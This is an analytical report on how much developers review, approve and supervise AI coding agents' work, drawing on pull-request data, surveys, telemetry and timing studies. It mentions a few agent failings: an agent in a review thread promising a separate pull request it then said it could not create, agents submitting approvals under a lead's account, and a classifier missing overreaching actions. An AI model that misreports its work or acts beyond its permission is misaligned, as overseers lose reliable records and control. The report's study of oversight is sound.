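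The label is also harder to apply when an agent opens pull requests from its own account. When Copilot does this, GitHub lists it as the author, so the developer who assigned the task can look like an outside reviewer.

### More reviews, fewer comments

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-authored pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. This is the best evidence in these data that people who delegate writing code still take part in reviewing it, although a developer's comments on their own agent's work count as human review.

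The overall share of pull requests that go unreviewed may have fallen from 52% to 13% partly because the mix of agents changed, since Codex, with its many unreviewed pull requests, dominated the early data. If 75% of Codex's pull requests and 10% of other agents' go unreviewed, Codex's share of all pull requests would have to drop from about 65% to 5% for the mix alone to explain the fall. That seems unlikely, so review practices probably changed too.

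Another of the study's measures, the share of projects that merged *all* their agents' pull requests without review, is less convincing. It fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, but it tends to fall whenever projects receive more pull requests. If each pull request independently has a 34% chance of going unreviewed, a project with one pull request has a 34% chance of reviewing none, and a project with two has a 12% chance.

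Agarwal and colleagues also found that, among projects that merged anything without review, the rate of unreviewed agent work was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The researchers suggest that people choose what to check by its apparent risk. That would be a sensible use of their time, but unreviewed tests are also risky if people rely on them to check everything else.

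Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less.

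Better code could produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find less to criticise. It would also raise the approval rate by reducing the number of reviews each pull request needs. If a reviewer asks for changes once before approving instead of twice, the approval rate rises from one review in three to one in two. Yu and colleagues found that approval of human-authored work fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But better agents would explain that finding equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly.

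The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People could be reviewing a larger share of agents' pull requests while writing less about each one. The periods they cover also barely overlap, because Yu and colleagues' data end about when the share of pull requests without any human review began to fall.

### How much work review takes

Reviewing agents' code might take more effort than reviewing a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people go through 11.8% more review rounds on AI-generated code. The figure comes from Zhong and colleagues, who counted comments per inline conversation. Conversations that a person started averaged 1.76 comments for human-written code and about 1.97 for agents' code.

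The count includes the agent's replies, so the figure doesn't mean that people did 11.8% more work. If a reviewer writes one comment and the agent answers "fixed", the conversation has two comments, but a person wrote only one. The figure also covers only code that somebody commented on. It comes from comparing 6,519 conversations about agents' code with 116,874 about people's.

Some of the extra exchanges waste people's time. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent promised to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create pull requests. A human contributor would rarely make this mistake.

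Agarwal and colleagues found that 50% of agent-authored pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-authored ones. In early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours for agent-authored pull requests and about eight hours for human-authored ones. But time to merge includes waiting, so a five-minute review can look long if the fix sat overnight first. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict comment counts and time to merge from what is known when a pull request opens, with only modest success. They conclude that reviewers' availability and each project's way of working probably matter a lot.

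Rahman and colleagues ask who bears the burden of review. They surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, all with code review experience. Most wouldn't reject a pull request just because AI wrote it. They were willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

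Delegation can therefore save one person work but create work later for someone else. A volunteer who gives the O'Brien bug to an agent might spend two minutes on it, while the project's maintainer spends half an hour finding out whether the fix also works for commas. The survey can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how much time it takes, because it relies on self-reports and reactions to described scenarios. The comment counts also wouldn't include a maintainer who decides that the pull request isn't worth reading.

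### What merge rates leave out

A merge rate is the share of pull requests that a project accepts. It is weak evidence about supervision because a high rate could mean that the agent's code was good or that reviewers were careless.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of an equal number of human-authored ones. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% needed no further changes before merging. The other 45.1% changed after submission, often through human revisions, so they are better evidence of human involvement. The unchanged ones may have had a thorough review that found nothing wrong, or no review at all.

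Agents' lower merge rates don't prove that reviewers are stricter with them either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in both groups. Without approval, 12% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, which their authors nearly always merged themselves.

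These figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people. If projects had merged unapproved pull requests from people as rarely as those from agents, the human rate would have been about 57%. So more than half of the gap comes from people merging their own work without anyone else's approval. When an agent works under the account of someone who can merge, as often happens with Claude Code, that person can also merge the agent's work without anyone else's approval.

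Chung and Hassan found that people carried out almost all merges of agents' pull requests, but a person can merge a pull request without reading the code. When an automated account did the merging, the log doesn't record who made the decision.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read a sample of individual pull requests. Of 364 that were merged, 79% had neither feedback that led to a revision nor commits from a reviewer, while 15.4% had one or the other. The latter share ranged from 29 of 49 merged pull requests for Copilot to one of 167 for Codex. Of 353 that were rejected, only 36% had visible technical faults. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. A rejection is therefore not good evidence that a reviewer found something wrong.

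Selection can also affect merge rates. In Cursor's June 2026 data on its cloud agents, longer conversations opened pull requests far more often than shorter ones, but their merge rate was 59% instead of 67%. Per 100 conversations, Cursor's figures work out to about 22 merged pull requests from one-turn conversations and at least 47 from those of 12 or more turns. Selection may have affected these figures because users choose when to stop, and someone who sees that the first attempt is hopeless may leave after one turn without opening a pull request. The figures therefore don't establish that closer supervision produces more pull requests of slightly lower quality.

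The pull request may also cause the extra turns. If a developer opens one after the first turn and then sends the agent 11 corrections from reviewers, the conversation falls in the longest group because of those corrections.

Harder tasks could explain the lower merge rate for longer conversations. If developers merged 75% of pull requests for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, regardless of conversation length, and easy tasks made up 68% of the one-turn group and 36% of the longest group, the merge rates would be 67% and 59%. The gap would appear even though the extra turns had no effect on merging.

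### How far public projects represent company code

Nearly all the review data come from public projects, but most code on GitHub is private. In a public project, a single maintainer can often merge anything. Companies are more likely to require approval from a second person, sometimes because auditors expect evidence of it. Graphite's *The median engineer receives 1 review before merging a PR*, an undated page from a company that sells code-review tools, reports that the median active developer at companies with over 100 committers merges after two reviews, compared with one overall. Where a second person must approve, a pull request reviewed only by its author can't be merged, so the 40% figure for public projects probably overstates how often this happens in companies.

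A required approval doesn't guarantee that a person read the code, or even that a person gave the approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech startup where agents submitted many approvals through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded them as the lead's, and the records can't show which ones the lead had decided on. One engineer there left the line-by-line reading to review agents, then checked their findings and made the decision. Companies can now also let an agent approve openly. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number a project requires.

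Public projects may also be stricter than companies because their maintainers often receive code from strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those 118 required human involvement. A company's reviewers usually know who submitted the code and can ask them about it, so they may approve it more readily. Company code therefore probably has more recorded approvals than public code, but the public data can't show whether people read company code more carefully.

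## What developers say about delegating and checking

Telemetry and GitHub's records don't show whether a developer read the code before committing it, so researchers also ask developers. In studies from 2025 and 2026, experienced developers mostly say they check what agents write, and only a minority of people say they could hand over most of their work. Many developers say they are less careful when approving an agent's actions than when reviewing its code.

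### Who answers the surveys

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The company set quotas by region and weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. The published results cover adoption but not how developers check the agents' work.

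*Agents on a leash* (2026), from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer website for programmers, reports a much lower figure. In late April 2026, 59% of about 1,100 respondents used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in 2025. The few weeks between the JetBrains and Stack Overflow surveys can't explain the 31-point gap between their results. JetBrains counted only people who program in certain jobs, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students, academic researchers and executives. Stack Overflow also asked a broader question, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?"

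Stack Overflow's larger annual survey ran for seven weeks in 2026 and drew 30,903 responses. Our World in Data warns that the respondents aren't a random sample, because people who use the site often are more likely to see the survey. This may leave out some of the heaviest delegators, since people who now take all their questions to an agent may never have seen the invitation. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents reported visiting the site less for simple questions.

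### How much they could hand over

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Sixty-eight of the survey respondents answered posts in internal Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents to "Estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". More than half chose 0–20%, the lowest of five bands. Yet on average they said they used Claude in 59% of their work. Most of them apparently used Claude often but felt they could seldom leave it to work unsupervised.

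The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate", and Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have meant work that needs no verification, while others included work that needs light oversight. For example, an engineer might give Claude 60 of 100 tasks, then study the results of 30, glance at 20 and never look at the other 10. That engineer would answer 10% (the lowest band) under the strict reading, or 30% (the next band up) under the loose one. The survey could therefore understate how much work people hand over with only a glance at the result.

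The question is also about what people *could* delegate, which may be more or less than they do delegate. In another survey, for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents select the kinds of work they are "typically comfortable" delegating fully. A developer who delegates a bug fix before a deadline but worries about it might not select bug fixes.

The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, covers far more people. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and analysed answers from about 9,700 respondents, roughly 30% of them in computer and mathematical occupations. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, choosing from five bands that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all".

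The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of respondents said AI can already handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% chose the top band. The headline overstates these results, because about half of respondents chose a band starting at 30% or higher, and only about 18% chose one starting at 60% or higher.

These answers look much higher than those of Anthropic's staff, but they aren't good evidence that delegation grew between the two surveys. The surveys differ in their respondents, occupations, models and questions. The later survey is about what AI can do, not what people would let it do unchecked. A developer may believe that Claude could repair the export alone and still read every line of the repair.

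Stack Overflow's April survey comes closer to asking about behaviour. In it, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes. But "autopilot" could mean running without approval prompts or merging without review, so a developer who turns off the prompts and reviews the diff afterwards could reasonably say that they do or don't use it.

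### Why they keep some of the work

Anthropic's interviewees tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The interviewees kept for themselves high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Some also kept very small jobs, because explaining the background to Claude would take longer than doing the work.

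The same preferences appear outside Anthropic. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers and counted which tasks they called suitable or unsuitable for agents. They mentioned small or simple tasks as suitable 33 times and unsuitable once, but mentioned business logic and work that needs domain knowledge as suitable twice and unsuitable 15 times.

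Developers therefore seem to consider how much work it will take to check the result before they delegate a task. The O'Brien bug is a good candidate for delegation because anyone can export one order and look at the name. If developers mostly choose such tasks, they can spend little time on each check without being careless. Several of Anthropic's interviewees expected to delegate more as the models improved.

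### What researchers saw developers do

Huang and colleagues also watched 13 professional developers work with agents between August and October 2025. Each session included an interview and 45 minutes of observation over Zoom, during which the participant worked on a task they had chosen.

Eleven of the 13 participants controlled the design of new features. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Four participants followed the agent's reasoning as it worked so they could intervene.

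Nine participants carefully reviewed every change. Three others, all working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last participant used the agent to explain a codebase and did the programming personally.

The title's claim that professionals "don't vibe" is thus a little too strong. *Vibe coding* usually means trusting the AI without reviewing its code, and the three participants who may not have read the code were also the least equipped to judge it. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. Better agents may have changed these habits since, and Huang and colleagues expected improvements to reduce the need for line-by-line review.

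*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, divides supervision more finely, into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand and updating reusable material. The researchers observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each and asked them to draw their workflows. They showed participants an established diagram of how humans supervise machines before the drawing exercise, so the study is better evidence of how developers organise supervision than of how much they supervise.

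Park and colleagues then analysed Reddit discussions in which developers described concentrating their effort on planning, giving some supervision to other agents, and turning repeated guidance into reusable material. Once a developer writes a correction into a project file, it no longer appears in later transcripts, although the developer's judgement still governs the result.

### Whether people really read the code

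Professional norms give developers a reason to overstate how much they check. In a small interview study by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, one engineer said, "Even if AI writes it, it has my name on it." Someone who feels this responsible probably reads more code, but will also find it harder to admit to skipping some. Anthropic's staff also didn't answer anonymously, so they may have wanted to appear careful and, as Anthropic acknowledges, to be positive about Claude.

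The term "checking" is as vague as "fully delegating". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The best-known trust figures don't settle whether people check. In the annual survey, 14,304 people said how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these shares:

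| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular answer is about being *able* to verify the output, so developers could choose it whether they test every export or skip the test knowing it would be easy.

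Stack Overflow reports that the share of developers who express some trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. Most of that rise probably comes from the new answer options. In the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted AI's accuracy (Tech Brew, 2025), which leaves about 23% who expressed neither trust nor distrust. The 2026 survey has no neutral answer, and Stack Overflow counts people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks as having some trust. Only about 23% in 2026 trusted it for "many tasks", whether or not those included important decisions.

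### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they approve agent actions and review diffs. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

This result is more credible than a claim of diligence, because respondents were admitting to something that makes them look worse. It also fits the very high approval rates in Claude Code. But a developer had to be lax about only one type of action to be counted. If there were eight types, and each developer had an independent 11% chance of being lax about each, 61% would be lax about at least one (1 − 0.89⁸). Many of these developers may approve file reads without checking them but review every shell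 command carefully.

Even so, careful code review can't make up for careless approvals, because the diff doesn't show the commands the agent ran.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. This knowledge may not be the cause, since heavy users probably see more incidents and also face more approval prompts. The amount of autonomy developers gave agents also varied much more from one developer to another than across each developer's activities, so an average may describe few developers well.

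The sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey platform, and offered $6 for a valid response. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, including 251 that people had completed too quickly. One discarded submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot. Surveys on AI use that screen less strictly may include many such answers.

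### Comparing answers with records

In a METR trial described by Huang and colleagues, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on only some of them. The developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with it. In the same trial, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. Their error about speed is a reason not to take the 75% literally, though it doesn't prove they were also wrong about their reading.

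For its staff study, Anthropic also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic takes this as support for the survey, since staff were delegating harder work with less oversight. These figures confirm that Claude did more between messages, but they don't measure whether staff read the code. The 4.1 human turns still include about three after the opening request, which fits the staff's description of working back and forth with Claude.

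Staff consistently said in interviews that they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, yet the share of transcripts involving code design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Both can be true if engineers choose the overall design and ask Claude to help plan the details, or if they use Claude to test their own ideas. Or they may have begun to delegate design without yet thinking of it that way.

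Survey answers and usage records agree quite well on the use of several agents. Stack Overflow found that 69% of respondents used a single agent in their current workflows. In OpenAI's Codex data from June 2026, about two thirds of users outside the company never ran two agents at once in a week. The populations differ, and someone can use several agents without running them at the same time, but people have little reason to misreport how many agents they use and can easily remember it.

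The Economic Index Survey allows a more direct comparison, because Anthropic linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. People with a larger share of automated sessions said AI could do more of their work alone. They may have learned this by delegating, or they may delegate because they already believed it. Respondents also put AI's share of their work higher than Anthropic's usage records suggest for their occupations. Anthropic says this is because the survey over-represents heavy AI users and few people do every task in their occupation. The records also leave out work that respondents do with other companies' AI.

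The linked results show that people's beliefs about AI at least roughly match how they use it. The results can't show whether people check as much as they claim, because the published answers don't cover checking.

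## What stands between a usage figure and a claim about human involvement

A usage figure could still mislead readers about how involved people are, even if every count and label were correct and no unsigned agent work were counted as human pull requests. Averages combine different users, shares don't show totals, and each measure covers only part of the work.

### When the users change

In Anthropic's early data, newer users ran full auto-approve about 20% of the time and the most experienced ones about 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall auto-approve rate is 30%. If new users then grow to three quarters of sessions, the rate falls to 25% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%). Developers would appear to have become more cautious, although nobody had changed a setting.

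A composition effect can also hide a real change. If both groups had raised their share by five points while the newcomers arrived, the average would again be 30% (0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 45%), even though everyone was delegating more. Anthropic suggests something similar for the median turn in Claude Code, which stayed near 45 seconds. It says it would expect this stability in a fast-growing product because new users give the agent less freedom.

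Review rates can also depend on which repositories and contributors are in the data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracks human review in open-source AI research projects on GitHub, using 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. For "fleet operators", contributors who submit unusually many pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%. In a constant panel of active repositories, review rates fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%, so part of the fall seems to come from changes in the mix of repositories. Pull requests with traces of AI were also reviewed less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people probably caused most of it.

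Following the same people over time avoids most of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.1-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New hires do not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output even more, 2.3-fold.

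### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a month and people review 80 of them. Agents then raise the number of pull requests to 300, and people review 120. The share reviewed has fallen from 80% to 40%, but people are doing 50% more reviews. At 15 minutes per review, the team's monthly reviewing time rises from 20 hours to 30, while the average time per pull request falls from 12 minutes to six.

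At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. So for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and left about 99 unreviewed, up from 11. The percentage alone doesn't show how much either number grew.

Most of the added reviews contained no comments. The share of pull requests with reviewer comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about 50%. If the initial number of pull requests is set to 100, the number with comments rose from 39 to 65, and the number with only a silent approval rose from 50 to 155. The number of reviewers grew by half, so the average reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and silently approved about twice as many. Some of those silent approvals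 may have come after a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Adding an automated reviewer can also increase the work people do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines GitHub projects that adopted Copilot's code reviewer. Afterwards, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each, which together would mean about 25% more comments. People also opened many more pull requests in the first month, so some of the extra work probably came from these contributions. In projects like these, the human share of all reviews could fall even though maintainers did more work.

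### Checking that moves to another stage

Developers can shift their checking from one stage of a task to another. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers described splitting large tasks into small ones while planning with the agent, which made the results easier to understand and test. Some then only glanced at the agent while it ran, or ignored it until it had finished. Telemetry from the run would show hardly any supervision, because most of it happened before and after the run.

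The kind of checking can also change within a review. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each, with 1 meaning the most time. When the pull request came from an AI, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06. Reviewers who work this way may leave fewer comments on GitHub even though they test the code more. However, ranks don't measure total time, so the respondents may spend more or less time overall on AI-authored pull requests.

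Checking can also move from people to software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes, with a median review time 35% shorter than for changes reviewed by people. The system takes only changes that Meta considers low-risk, which people would probably have reviewed quickly too. One aim is to leave reviewers more attention for riskier changes. The share of changes with a human reviewer falls by the same amount whether reviewers spend the saved time on riskier changes, which keeps the total amount of human checking the same, or on something else, which reduces it.

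Developers may not notice that their work has shifted from writing code to checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and 80% and then 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only activity on which they reported spending more time, and only slightly more. The study suggests that engineers may not count scanning an assistant's output or deciding whether to accept a suggestion as "code review". A survey that measures only code review would then miss much of the new checking.

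### One day's work under two methods

Suppose the developer at the online shop has three changes to make in a day: the O'Brien repair, a new invoice layout and a discount code. The developer could work in two ways, and in both the agent takes 120 actions and runs for 80 minutes.

With the first method, the developer keeps the permission prompts on, types short requests, accepts most of the agent's suggestions, and merges once the tests pass. With the second, the developer writes a detailed plan, switches on auto mode, and afterwards reads every changed line and tries the export. This table uses the same measures as the published studies, but the values are invented.

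| Measure | Approve each step | Plan and review | Which looks more supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn | 2 minutes (40 turns) | 20 minutes (4 turns) | Approve each step |
| Planning decisions made by the user | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Plan and review |
| Actions approved by hand | 120 | 0 | Approve each step |
| Interruptions | 2 (5% of turns) | 1 (25% of turns) | Depends on the unit |
| Pull requests read before merging | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Plan and review |

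If a developer switched from the first method to the second, an analyst with only telemetry would probably conclude that the developer had stopped supervising the agent, while an analyst with labelled transcripts would see the developer taking charge. GitHub's records might not help, because a developer who reads the changes in an editor leaves three merged pull requests without a comment under either method.

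Developer time is another way to rank the two methods. If an approval takes five seconds and a short request takes a minute, the first method takes 50 minutes of the developer's time. If planning takes 35 minutes and reviewing takes 45, the second takes 80. Despite the extra time, the second method is less safe in at least one way, because the developer can't refuse a dangerous command before it runs.

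### Runs that the studies leave out

Anthropic's study of decisions in Claude Code sessions excludes unattended runs, as well as use through third-party editors and software kits for building Claude Code into other programs. Anthropic explains that much of the excluded use is automated, with nobody conversing with the agent, and that Anthropic can't see the whole session even when a user is present. Johnston and colleagues also leave scripted runs out of their runtime figures for Codex.

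These exclusions make sense in studies of how people and agents work together, but they remove the runs where a person is least likely to be present. Suppose a company has 100 interactive sessions a week, in which users make 70% of the planning decisions, and 10 unattended runs, in which they make 20%. The average over all 110 is about 65%. If the unattended runs grow to 100, the average falls to 45%, but a study of only the interactive sessions would still report 70%. The reported figure could even rise if developers moved their most routine jobs into scripts and kept interactive sessions for jobs that needed discussion.

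People supervise some of the excluded use. Someone working in a third-party editor has the code on the screen and may follow it more closely than someone at a command line. An unattended run may also end in a pull request that a person reads carefully.

Little is known about how much use is missing from the data. Anthropic calls the non-interactive part "a substantial share of activity" and says measuring it is a priority, but doesn't give a number. Jellyfish Research hasn't separated scripted runs from interactive ones, so its telemetry doesn't help. The best clue may be Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, where at most 73% involved a person and so at least 27% apparently did not. But the sample counts single calls and includes work other than coding, so the 27% can't be read as a share of coding sessions.

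Repository data also miss work that never becomes a commit. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared agent use with commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains over five weeks. Up to about two fifths of the tokens the engineers used did not vary with the week's output. In a separate company survey, technical staff evaluated the agents they had used, and in 89% of these evaluations they had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. A developer who spends the morning questioning an agent about possible designs is closely involved in the work, but the discussion doesn't appear on GitHub.

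### Activity without understanding

None of the usage series records whether a person read and understood what they let through. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how far activity and understanding can diverge. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

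The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%), although in 65 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its code. Their targeted tests or questions produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant. Someone reading a log of checking activity would therefore see checking in 92% of cases. Asking the participants wouldn't have corrected this impression, because they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

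Professional developers would probably do better on code they know. Only seven participants called themselves advanced Python programmers, and they fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Success rates also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. So the 39% is not an estimate for ordinary work, but the experiment is good evidence that a count of checks can greatly overstate how much people verify.

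### Who chooses the figures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor hold most of the detailed usage data and sell the products that the data describe. Johnston and colleagues all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI staff reviewed their paper. A company in this position can mislead readers by choosing which accurate findings to publish. In the invented example of the shop, a company promoting auto mode could report only the planning decisions and the careful final reviews, while one selling tools for monitoring agents could report only the 20-minute turns and the absence of approvals.

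In the announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". It doesn't say whether these users were already more productive before they switched, which seems likely if keen users switch first. The 97% approval rate in the same post reflects badly on Anthropic's older design, but it also supports the case for the new one.

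Commercial interests can also affect the advice drawn from the data. In February, Anthropic recommended that policymakers not require people to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. An AI company benefits from such advice. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers supports the advice, but the company designed that experiment itself.

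However, the companies also publish a good deal that doesn't help their marketing. Anthropic has disclosed how often auto mode's classifier missed overreaching actions, and has said that an apparent surge in automation was partly temporary. OpenAI has reported that its agents fail or need help on most of the longer tasks its own researchers give them. Both companies define their measures and list many of their limits, and much of the criticism in this report relies on their footnotes. This openness makes invented or badly distorted figures unlikely, but readers still can't tell which other figures the companies calculated and decided not to publish.

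Outside researchers can reduce the problem if a company gives them its data. The company that He and colleagues studied took no part in the analysis or writing, and none of its employees was an author. The researchers published their analysis code but not the data, which belong to the company, so nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same records.

### Studies that time people

Figures in hours usually measure the agent's time, even when they seem to describe a person's. Anthropic writes that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool, but explains in a footnote that this is time the agent was running, not hands-on work. The JetBrains study by Agarwal and colleagues states that its data do not include the engineers' own time, which it calls "the larger cost".

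A few studies from 2026 measure people's time directly, though only in short sessions. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application. The sessions, held in March, lasted up to two hours and 15 minutes. The researchers classified every moment as one of 14 activities, such as writing a prompt, watching the agent, reading code or testing.

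The group averages imply that the ten developers spent about 19% of the session watching the agent work, or about 26 minutes of a full-length session. They spent far less time reading source code. The four who did well on both the automated tests and the questions about their work spent 1.5% of their time on this, or about two minutes. The four who did poorly on both spent 7.7%, although one person accounted for most of that.

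The five developers who could best explain their work had watched the agent for about 27% of the session, compared with 11% for the other five. Watching may have helped them understand the code, or people who understood it may have found watching more worthwhile. With five people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests, more than most of the others, and then told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

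Time on screen is also an imperfect measure of attention, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, because people can leave a window open while looking elsewhere. Eye tracking is a better measure. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports that reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated than at identical code without the label. The difference was up to 15 seconds for code that took more than 20 seconds to review, and negligible for code that took less time. Removing an agent's signature may therefore shorten the review as well as distort the statistics.

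Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect after they found it, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking for longer finds more defects. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, which a log of clicks and messages would record as inactivity.

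### The data that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the minutes people spend on each merged change, including time spent repairing it later. Researchers would need to follow a fixed group of developers, so that newcomers couldn't move the average. They would also need to separate changes by type and risk, because an overall average would hide a team's sensible choice to spend less time on spelling corrections and more on payment code.

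Here is what such data might look like for one team and one kind of change. All the numbers are invented.

| Human minutes per merged change | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding and describing what to do | 10 | 15 |
| Writing code | 60 | 5 |
| Approving actions and watching the agent | 0 | 5 |
| Testing and reviewing | 20 | 25 |
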